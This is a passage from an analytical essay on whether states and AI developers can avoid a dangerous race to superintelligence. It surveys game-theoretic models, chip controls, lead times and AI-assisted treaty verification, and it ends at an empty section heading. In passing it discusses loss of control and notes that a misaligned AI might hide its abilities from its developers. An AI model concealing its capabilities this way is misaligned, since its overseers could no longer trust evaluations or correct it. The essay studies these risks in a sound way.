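Throughout the model, raising *μ* or lowering enmity never makes a disaster more likely, and complete ignorance is never worse than knowledge. Other results depend on the numbers. In the third row, sharing information about capabilities is safer than keeping it private, but in the fourth it is more dangerous. Adding teams never reduces the danger when teams know no capabilities or all of them, but it can when each team knows only its own. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with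 two such teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

The model also ends when the first team finishes, on the assumption that the first AI decides the outcome. People who would rely on a careful leader hope this is true, but even then the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

### What happens when rivals can respond

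Real developers can slow down, watch each other and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only above the threshold.

The outcome depends on how large that risk is. If it is low, permanent restraint cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing. If it is high, an endless race cannot last, because a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly even when its rival keeps racing. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of the examples, a leader that pauses until its rival draws level gets a payoff of 0.3396 if the rival races regardless, compared with 0.3448 for racing on. That small difference is enough to keep the race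 going. If the rival would slow down after catching up, both firms do better with restraint.

So two firms might keep AI safe without signing anything, although each would have to see what the other was doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when a firm can hide a new model for some time before releasing it. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that ignorance was safest, because their teams choose only once and knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. When teams can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets them react if a rival speeds up, and the threat of that reaction discourages the rival from doing so.

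Other models are less encouraging. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an unsafe AI would harm everyone no matter who built it, so each side faces the same danger whether it comes first or second, and only the prize affects its choice. This holds only if the danger is about the same whoever wins, which a careful leader would deny. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer who takes it. Developers who ignore safety move faster and save money, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. People who study races need to decide which description fits AI, since a personal risk discourages recklessness much more than a shared one.

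Competition also matters within countries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, under three levels of personal risk. People chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A game between volunteers is a poor guide to governments, but the finding weakens the case for relying on a careful leader, because the leader's rivals are behind and may take more risks.

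### What racing does to safety research

In these models, safety is either a level that a team chooses or a threshold that rises by itself. In practice somebody has to do the safety research, and a race may slow it down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base this argument on a simple picture by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Safety research raises the level of AI ability that a developer can safely handle, while the ability of the developer's systems also rises. To stay safe, the developer must keep its systems below the level it can handle, so it must be able to measure both and stop when they get too close.

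Racing makes it harder for developers to stop when tests find a problem. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and a bad result is of little use to a developer that will release the model anyway. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

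A reasonable counterargument is that slowing AI development would also slow safety work, because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and those systems may do some of the research themselves. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful models. But it disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that the company had not kept its promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power. One company's broken promise does not prove the general claim, but it is what we would expect if the claim were true.

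If racing slows safety research, the race models are too optimistic. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is easier to sustain when that research moves quickly, so slowing it would make it harder for anyone to stop racing.

Alignment would also not prevent the misuse by dictators or the preventive wars that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. They add that people might gradually hand over power to obedient systems, because anyone who refused would fall behind. Legislation and diplomacy take time, and a single laboratory cannot carry them out for everyone.

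Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing would make sense if AI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate everyone else, and the danger were small. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racing rival 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. With these values, racing is no better than restraint if the rival shows restraint, but still better if the rival races. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

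### How long is the lead?

Nobody can measure the lead directly, but comparing the best models with open ones, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough idea of how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best models by about four months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

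Both estimates have limits. A company may have an unreleased model well ahead of anything the testers have seen, and a Chinese company may have one too. The gap on cyber tasks may differ from the gap on scientific research. Still, a company that plans to use its lead to work on safety should assume that it has months to do so, and that some of that time will go to staying ahead of its domestic competitors.

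A lead can last longer than its size in months suggests, because a follower learns from the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) separates the follower's own research from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it catches up. In the main example, a follower that is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. It would need only six if it had kept up entirely through its own research, and a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need about four and a half.

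If a lead of four to seven months stretched in the same way, it would allow a pause of roughly eight to fourteen months. How much that would achieve depends on how productive safety research is, and guesses differ widely. McAleese thought that a year of research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, so even fourteen months would barely help. Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent, which would make the same lead very valuable. He chose that rate to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring it. The claim that safe AI needs an international agreement depends on a rate closer to Gan's.

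The best support for the careful leader comes from Gan's results for a pause, which start from a scenario where racing at full speed is extremely dangerous.

| | Chance of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both countries pause for 12 months | 27% |

The leader continues its safety research during the pause, and so does the follower if it pauses too. An agreement lowers the risk by only two points more than a pause by the leader alone would. The leader could not pause for much more than a year without losing its lead, but two countries pausing together could do so for longer.

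### The builders who come second

These figures rest on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced level of AI also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to intervene. Gan also tried assuming that the other country keeps going until it reaches the same level. After a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent on the first assumption and 79 per cent on the second, and almost all of the difference comes from the country that finishes second. An agreement that only paused development would not solve this problem either, because that country would still have to be careful, or somebody would have to stop it.

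Deflecting an asteroid once protects everyone, but one laboratory's safe AI does nothing by itself to make the next laboratory's AI safe. This turns a single-best-effort problem back into a weakest-link problem, in which safety depends on the least careful developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were probably nowhere near success, but cheaper computing and the spread of methods could bring more of them closer.

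Suppose a leader builds a system with a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and ten others later build systems with a 5 per cent risk each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 41 per cent. If all ten adopted the leader's method and matched its 1 per cent, that chance would be about 10 per cent. If three refused, it would be about 21 per cent.

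Publishing an alignment method works best if the method doesn't make a model slower to train or less useful, because a desperate competitor in a race might skip one that does. Some builders might also underestimate the danger and think they don't need the method. Publishing it could even speed builders up, because many techniques that make AI follow instructions also make it more useful.

The leader could instead stop the others, but that would require a large advantage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would provide one. Competitors can also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level means resisting the best efforts of a powerful state. A rival that expected to lose everything might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the leader could use its advantage,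 and it would have more reason to attack if the leader's power to stop everyone else were more credible.

Deterrence is another possible substitute for an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states threaten to disable any project that gets close to superintelligence, so that nobody dares to build one. This needs no treaty, but everybody must understand the threat. The threat would also weaken as developers learned to do without huge data centres that others can attack. They think deterrence could gain time, at some risk of nuclear war. Because of that risk, it would be an odd strategy for anyone who wants AI because they fear nuclear war.

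### Holding the lead with chip controls

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in early 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the best-known case for relying on a lead. He thinks that if companies in democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to enforce a promise to stop. He instead wants democracies to stay ahead and use some of that advantage to be careful.

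Amodei's argument depends on computer chips. He calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and says China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in large numbers. He expects powerful AI to arrive within those years, so he argues that refusing to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to China would slow the country down when it matters most. He compares selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

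He also fears that, because each generation of AI can help design the next, whoever is ahead when this process takes off might become impossible to catch. Defending against hostile AI would require AI of similar power, and he is not sure that even nuclear weapons would deter a country that had such AI. He wants to be certain that no authoritarian state develops it first.

The simplest form of the consistency objection does not apply to this position. Amodei is pessimistic about persuading rivals to stop, but his plan for safety does not depend on persuading them. His position still faces several objections.

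An advantage of several years in making chips has produced a lead of only months in AI models, if the estimates from 2026 are about right. Chinese companies bought chips before the controls tightened, have obtained more since, and have learned to use them efficiently. Amodei could answer that computing power will matter more once AI does most of the research, because a country with more chips could then run more AI researchers.

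Chip controls also do not slow the spread of ideas. In Gan's example, the follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly represents hardware limits, adds 1.3 months, while halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9. He does not estimate the cost of either, and the comparison depends on his assumption that the follower mostly copies. Chip controls would be the better tool against a rival that did its own research. But a leader that guards its chips and publishes its ideas, or lets others steal them, may get little from the controls.

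A third objection concerns how the leader uses its time. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself says that export controls and transparency laws are "not enough". He proposes that independent testers check the most powerful models for risks in four areas, including loss of control, and that the US government be able to block unsafe ones. Even without a treaty, a national law like this could keep American companies from racing each other. Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down.

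However, domestic rules can backfire if a foreign rival ignores them. In Gan's example, a limit on the monthly risk the leader may take lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent. But if the rival races, the same limit raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent. It slows the leader just as AI is becoming most dangerous, so the rival catches up and both countries spend longer running dangerous systems. Rules that spread the delay more evenly work better. Reserving 25 per cent of computing power for safety and allowing 5 per cent for making AI more capable lowers the global risk to 41 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the scenario, but the timing of a slowdown plainly matters.

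Amodei says that building AI has made him sceptical of theoretical arguments that AI will seek power. Häggström replies that Amodei should explain what he has seen that refutes them. Amodei has also claimed that everyone in the industry would know if a company had what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but Häggström points out that a misaligned AI might hide its abilities. A plan that relies on a careful leader needs that leader to judge correctly when to be careful, and to be free of the ambition that Häggström suspects in Amodei.

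Finally, chip controls could make an agreement more or less likely. They could help by widening the leader's lead, which gives it more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, the follower would at first need twelve months to catch up, but after two years of a joint pause it would need less than six, because its stock of chips keeps growing. The agreement is worth the burden of monitoring only until about month 19. If the two countries started with equal computing power, an agreement with the same burden could not begin at all. But a country that expects to lose the race gains more from cheating. When the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50 to 55 per cent, the agreement lasts only until about month 11. China could also become less willing to sign anything if it regards the controls as an attempt to keep it weak. Whether chip controls help therefore depends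 on whether the extra time for the leader outweighs the follower's grievance and its stronger incentive to cheat.

### What the defender has to assume

The objection fails if a careful leader can do the work of an agreement. That takes three things:

1. The leader's advantage lasts as long as the remaining safety research takes.
2. The leader spends it on that research, and does not use it all to move further ahead.
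3. Later builders adopt the leader's method, or the leader can stop them.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the risk without an agreement is 20 per cent. For a pessimist about both kinds of agreement, it would have to be about 9.9 per cent for building AI to leave the total risk unchanged. Suppose a successful leader lowers the risk to 3 per cent, as an agreement would, and an unsuccessful one leaves it at 20. The leader must then succeed about 59 per cent of the time to bring the average down to 9.9. If the three conditions for success are equally likely, each given the ones before it, each must have a chance of about 84 per cent. At 70 per cent each, the leader succeeds about a third of the time, and building AI raises the total risk from 9.2 to about 13 per cent.

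The objection would therefore apply again if the leader had only a short lead, safety research were slow, or the safety method took many resources. It would also apply if many groups could build superintelligence soon after the first group did, since the leader would have to persuade or stop them all.

Pessimism about states also gives reason to doubt that the second condition can be met. Governments that will not give up warheads because they fear their rivals may, for the same reason, refuse to let their companies slow down. The defender needs the leading state to hold back while a rival is only months behind, without the assurance of a treaty. The third condition is even harder to meet. Without an agreement, it requires either a method so cheap that even reckless builders use it, or a leader strong enough to stop all the reckless ones without starting a war.

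## Does the danger to the builder make restraint easier than with weapons?

A state that fears its own project might slow down without a treaty, or sign one it would otherwise refuse. A government that builds a nuclear bomb can expect to keep control of it, and usually feels safer for having it. But if a government builds a superintelligence it cannot control, it becomes one of the victims, so even a state that cared nothing for foreigners would have a reason to hold back.

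If this is right, the consistency objection is weak in its third premise, that whatever defeats arms agreements would hurt an AI agreement at least as much. One reason arms agreements fail is that states will not give up a weapon they think their survival depends on, whereas their survival might depend on not having uncontrollable AI.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) attributes the difference to autonomy, since nuclear weapons need human operators and a superintelligence would act on its own. That autonomy can also count against restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks nobody can stop the race. Ash points out that a state can hold bombs in reserve to punish an attack. If superintelligence is as dangerous as campaigners believe, he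 writes, making it and firing it are "the same action". A state that holds back would then have nothing to retaliate with.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman try to settle the matter in *The Manhattan Trap* by granting the advocates of racing their own assumptions. There are two:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States are rational, understand this, and want above all to survive.

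The case for racing requires both assumptions. If AI improved armies only gradually, rivals could keep up, so the advantage has to arrive suddenly. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the losing state could still threaten to retaliate. And a state that did not understand what superintelligence could do would have no reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions but do not claim that the assumptions are true.

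The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's or Russia's nuclear weapons, those countries would see the project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres or chip factories with cyber weapons, ordinary missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. In one war game about such a race, states that had fallen behind regularly turned to military force. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals did not grasp what was happening, but then it would have no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but that would be very hard at such a size. Rivals might also hold back if they thought they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Good security doesn't help much either, because stopping China from stealing the research would preserve the American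 lead but give China more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the racers' own assumptions increase the danger. A system that could overpower every army would be the most dangerous thing anyone could lose control of. A sudden advantage also implies that the system's abilities are growing very fast, probably too fast for researchers to check that their control methods still work.

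The third danger is concentrated power, which remains even if the system obeys. The company, agency or official in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over foreigners, and could carry out a coup. Advocates of an American project usually want to protect liberal democracy from Chinese authoritarianism, but on this argument an American victory could end liberal democracy at home.

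A state would have to get past all three dangers to win anything. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would rather nobody built superintelligence, so the race is a trust dilemma. They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back while the other side builds. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections would not have to be very good.

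This result depends largely on the gap between 10 and 2, which is an assumption. Katzke and Futerman also give an example that ends badly. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A state that cares only about its survival then builds, even though both countries could have been safer. It would hold back if something lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build from 20 per cent to below 10.

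Like the consistency objection, this argument is an internal critique, but it leads in the opposite direction. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' belief in the power of superintelligence is a reason for optimism about treaties. A defender of risky AI could even use their argument to explain why states that fail to agree on warheads might agree on AI.

### How fear changes the game

Whether the race is a trust dilemma depends on how likely the two sides think catastrophe is. The essay on the prisoner's dilemma shows this with a simple model, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each side gets 0. A side gets 10 if it wins and −10 if its rival's AI wins, and both sides get −90 in a catastrophe. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and the first system built decides the outcome.

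Suppose both sides believe there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if anyone builds. If a state that builds alone gains 10 when there is no catastrophe and loses 90 when there is, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5.

| 5% chance of catastrophe | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both build and expect to lose. Now suppose they come to believe the chance is 20 per cent.

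| 20% chance of catastrophe | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Building alone now gives A an average payoff of −10, so A prefers not to build if B holds back. If B builds, A still builds too, because its payoff is −18 if it builds and −26 if it doesn't. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma, even though winning is as attractive and losing as frightening as before.

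The change happens at a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, where 0.9 × 10 equals 0.1 × 90. Ash thinks a deal would need a chance well above 50 per cent. In this model, that is true only for someone who thinks catastrophe is at most as bad as winning is good.

A greater fear of losing would not turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the 10 per cent figure comes from comparing building alone with nobody building, and A does not lose to B in either case. It would, however, make A need more confidence in B before holding back.

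| Believed chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed if losing costs 10 | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Just above the threshold, A would need almost perfect verification. If both sides were very afraid of AI, spies and satellites might provide enough. A state that considers defeat about as bad as extinction can still agree to hold back, but it needs much better evidence that its rival is holding back too.

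### The cost at which a moratorium pays

Roussel and colleagues instead fix the chance of catastrophe and ask how bad states must think a catastrophe would be before a moratorium serves their interests. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins, a figure they base on surveys of experts, and zero if a pausing state wins.

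A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. Both sides lose *C* in a catastrophe. Each side's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and on σ, the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. When σ is small, a little extra speed nearly decides the race. If two states are equal and σ is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

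If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1

where *L* is the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. The part with the exponential measures how much racing improves the odds. For equal states with *W* at 1, the threshold is about 1.6. Catastrophe would have to be at least 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races.

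| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **More uncertainty, σ = 0.2** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Smaller winner's advantage, *W* = 0.7** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **Leader with an 88% chance of winning** | Any cost | 1.4 |
| **That leader's rival** | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Equal states in the first row both race if the cost is below 1.6, and both pause without needing any assurance if it is above 8.9. In between, they face a trust dilemma. If one state is well ahead and both put the cost at 2.5, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to overtake it. A leader's fear for itself can therefore make it careful without making anyone else careful, which is a problem for plans that rely on a careful leader.

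People who think extinction is possible would probably put *C* far above 1.6, perhaps above 16.4. With *C* that high, the model predicts that states will pause without a treaty. States have not paused, so their leaders either see much less danger or do not decide the way the model assumes.

The model also makes the moratorium look like less of a sacrifice than it would be. In the model, pausing means developing superintelligence with complete safety, so two pausing states still finish the race, each with its usual chance of winning. This is closer to a promise to build AI safely than to a ban, and it assumes that enough caution removes all the danger, though nobody knows whether it can. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. States choose only once, both consider catastrophe equally bad, and each behaves like one person, although real governments have elections to win.

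They argue that perceived costs are rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that many people worry about AI, but it shows less about how heads of government weigh catastrophe against defeat, and the evidence from governments is already old. In September 2026, President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

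### If the rival is going to build anyway

The finance scholar David Tan reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two players are close to deploying a powerful AI, and each assumes that if it waits, the other will go first. Each therefore expects to face the shared danger whether it deploys or waits, so the danger doesn't affect its choice.

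If deployment carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 90 for each side, the prize is 10 and deploying costs 1, then going first is worth 8 − 18 − 1, or −11. Coming second is worth −18, even if defeat itself does no harm. So each side deploys, although it expects a loss. It deploys whenever the prize is above 1.25, but deployment is worth doing for its own sake only when the prize is above 23.75. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". If the loss from catastrophe were 180, the upper limit would rise to 46.25 but the lower one would stay at 1.25, so the greater danger would not make either side stop.

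He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason each side has to wait. A state that holds back from building AI has no such safety if its rival's AI could kill everyone anyway. The danger to the builder therefore restrains a state only if not building would remove that danger.

Restraint becomes harder if each builder trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a company thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its competitor's has 70 per cent. By its own estimate, building first lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 90, that reduction is worth 9, nearly as much as the prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the harm a builder expects from a catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may be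 in the greatest hurry to build it.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a version of the same argument for general readers. The institute argues that states will race despite a high risk of catastrophe because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. Since extinction would also end sovereignty, this reasoning makes sense only if defeat is nearly certain for a state that waits and catastrophe is much less certain for a state that builds.

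This is consistent with the trust dilemma. Tan studies what happens when the rival is already building, which is the right-hand column of the tables above, and there the frightened state builds too. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable if the harm from uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of coming first. Tan says their model describes a choice made before the race, while he describes one made during it. If he is right, the danger to the builder helps states avoid starting a race much more than it helps them stop one.

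His result also depends on the race ending with the first deployment, so that joining it adds no danger. If a losing state's AI could also cause a catastrophe, two projects with a 20 per cent risk each would create a total risk of 36 per cent. In the earlier example, A would expect −32.4 from joining the race and −26 from staying out, so it should stay out even if B builds. But if A considered defeat as bad as catastrophe, it would join, because it would expect −58 from joining and −90 from staying out.

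### Beliefs that leaders do not share

Both the trust dilemma and the moratorium depend on what the people in charge believe. According to the forum essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". The essay concludes that these leaders should see cooperation with China as possible. But 10 per cent is the point at which the example changes from one game to the other, so on those payoffs the leaders who give a number may be only just worried enough for cooperation to be possible. They also run companies rather than states. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though the essay acknowledges that it is hard for an outsider to know what he meant.

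One side's fear is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose A puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent. B builds regardless of what A does. A knows this, so it builds too, and the result is the race that A most wanted to avoid. In a related problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, any one party can act alone, so the least cautious decides for everybody. If five developers judged the danger independently and each had an 80 per cent chance of judging it too high to continue, the chance that all five stopped would be only about one in three.

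Leaders may also gain from building AI even when their citizens lose. Citizens should fear the concentrated power described in *The Manhattan Trap*, but a president or party secretary who expected to hold it might not. One reader of the forum essay adds that building quickly could let a powerful person live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The essay's writer doubts that many people in government think like this, though heads of AI companies might. The reader replies that politicians will start to take longer lives seriously at about the same time as extinction. Bostrom's simplest model implies that a person with ten years left should accept even a 99 per cent chance of death for a chance to live almost indefinitely.

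Some historical evidence suggests that danger at home does not always restrain governments. Anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, but the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. That danger was local, and leaders in the Kremlin were unlikely to catch the disease. A superintelligence beyond anyone's control would threaten the leaders too.

Finally, people disagree about whether survival matters more than avoiding defeat. When scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. The Manhattan Project scientists calculated that the risk was tiny before they went ahead, but no comparable calculation exists for superintelligence.

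### What one state can do

Fear might also lead states to take useful steps that need no agreement. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn the United States that China might win a race, that the race might cause a war, and that both countries might lose control of the resulting AI.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would provoke an attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which makes each reluctant to bomb the other's data centres. An attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about crises over Taiwan and its chip factories, and about governments letting AI take part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Political disbelief is also a problem for the trust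 dilemma, because leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy won't hold back out of fear of it.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing yet. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American companies and officials largely invented the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The evidence is mixed. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with an investment of more than $53 billion, though this is one company's plan and not a national programme. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the United States is still in the left-hand column of the tables, where holding back is the better choice for a state that fears catastrophe. Talk of an inevitable race could push both countries into the other column.

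One proposal is for each country to do its own safety research and share the results. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Americans gained from this because a stolen or mistakenly fired Soviet warhead could have hit an American city. The same reasoning applies to alignment methods, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Sharing them would also signal that a country did not want a race.

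The danger to the builder supports this kind of cooperation best, because a state uses a safety method for its own protection and nobody has to check that it does. A hurried developer may still skip a method that takes a lot of time or money. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a moratorium, partly because better AI methods will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Two governments' shared fear would do little to stop a developer outside their control.

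### How far this helps the defender of risky AI

The danger to the builder gives the defender a reason to expect more from AI talks than from disarmament talks. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both thought catastrophe likely, neither would want to break an AI agreement first, and they could tolerate weaker inspections than a nuclear treaty needs. In the earlier example, the pessimist about weapons needed the chance of an AI agreement to be about 0.64. That figure might be reasonable if both governments thought catastrophe likely, but a defender who relies on this has to show that they do, or soon will.

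The necessity claim makes restraint harder, because persuading governments that the world needs AI also gives them a reason to race for it. If leaders believe that AI would also free them from the threat of nuclear war and engineered pathogens, they will value winning more. Suppose the value of winning rises from 10 to 30, and catastrophe still costs 90. The game is then a trust dilemma only if leaders believe the chance of catastrophe is above 25 per cent, up from 10 per cent before.

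Timing is a further difficulty, since the defender needs somebody to build the AI eventually. Suppose that two frightened states pause at a 20 per cent risk and that safety research slowly lowers it. With the original payoffs, each state would want to build first as soon as the risk fell below 10 per cent, and the trust dilemma would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the defender is counting on AI with a 3 per cent risk, fear will make the two states wait only until the risk reaches 10 per cent. To wait until it fell to 3 per cent, they would need an agreement strong enough to hold back rivals who both wanted to break it, which is the kind that the pessimist thinks states cannot make.

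## Could AI itself supply the agreement that states cannot reach?

An agreement between rivals who both want to break it needs strong checks and enforcement. Pessimists about arms control think states can supply neither. Defenders of risky AI can reply that AI could supply both. Human inspectors miss things and steal secrets, diplomats bluff, and new governments abandon old promises. If AI did this work better, the failure of arms control before AI would be weak evidence about agreements made with AI's help.

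Technology has removed an obstacle to arms control before. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each superpower photograph the other from the air. By 1972 satellites were photographing both countries anyway, and the SALT I agreement relied on them to check its limits on missiles.

The reply is reasonable in principle, but its defender still has to explain how AI would remove the cause of failure, which includes the difficulty of checking an agreement safely and states' unwillingness to limit themselves.

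### An inspector that answers yes or no

Thorough inspections tend to expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that AI could ease this problem. They think all the major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody develops biological weapons, but cannot easily verify or enforce such a promise. A program that monitored without passing on what it saw might let them. It could work like this:

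1. Two governments agree on the program and on one question, such as whether a vaccine plant is growing a banned organism.
2. The program runs on a sealed computer inside the plant, with access to its records, cameras and instruments.
3. It reports only yes or no.
4. Technicians from both sides destroy the computer's memory.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would let a state safely accept more monitoring. If a sealed inspector raised the limit in the earlier example from 60 to 80 per cent, A could get the 71 per cent it needed against a fast-building rival, and the two could reach an agreement even if their relations did not improve.

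The host would have to be sure that the machine sends out no secrets, and the visitors would have to be sure that the host has not altered it or fed it false records. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure plutonium from warheads and show inspectors only a red or a green light, but they never put it into use. Both sides would find it harder to check an AI's judgment of whether a laboratory's work is innocent, because the AI would have to interpret evidence rather than measure a few physical quantities.

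Accuracy matters too, because most laboratories are innocent. Suppose that 5 out of 10,000 laboratories are secretly making weapons, and that the program catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would then flag about 100 innocent laboratories and 4 or 5 guilty ones. Progress in AI could help arms control by reducing these false alarms. If better AI cut them to 1 in 10,000 innocent laboratories, the program would wrongly flag only about one.

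MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine AI delegates that negotiate for their governments, report only the final deal and forget everything else. Suppose China would secretly accept any cap on warheads above 1,000, and the United States any cap below 1,500. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other would then insist on a cap close to it. Two delegates who knew both limits could propose 1,250. But each government would have to believe that the other's delegate forgets, and could allow only a few rounds of talks, because a rival could work out its limit from a series of failed offers.

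### The proposal to the United Nations

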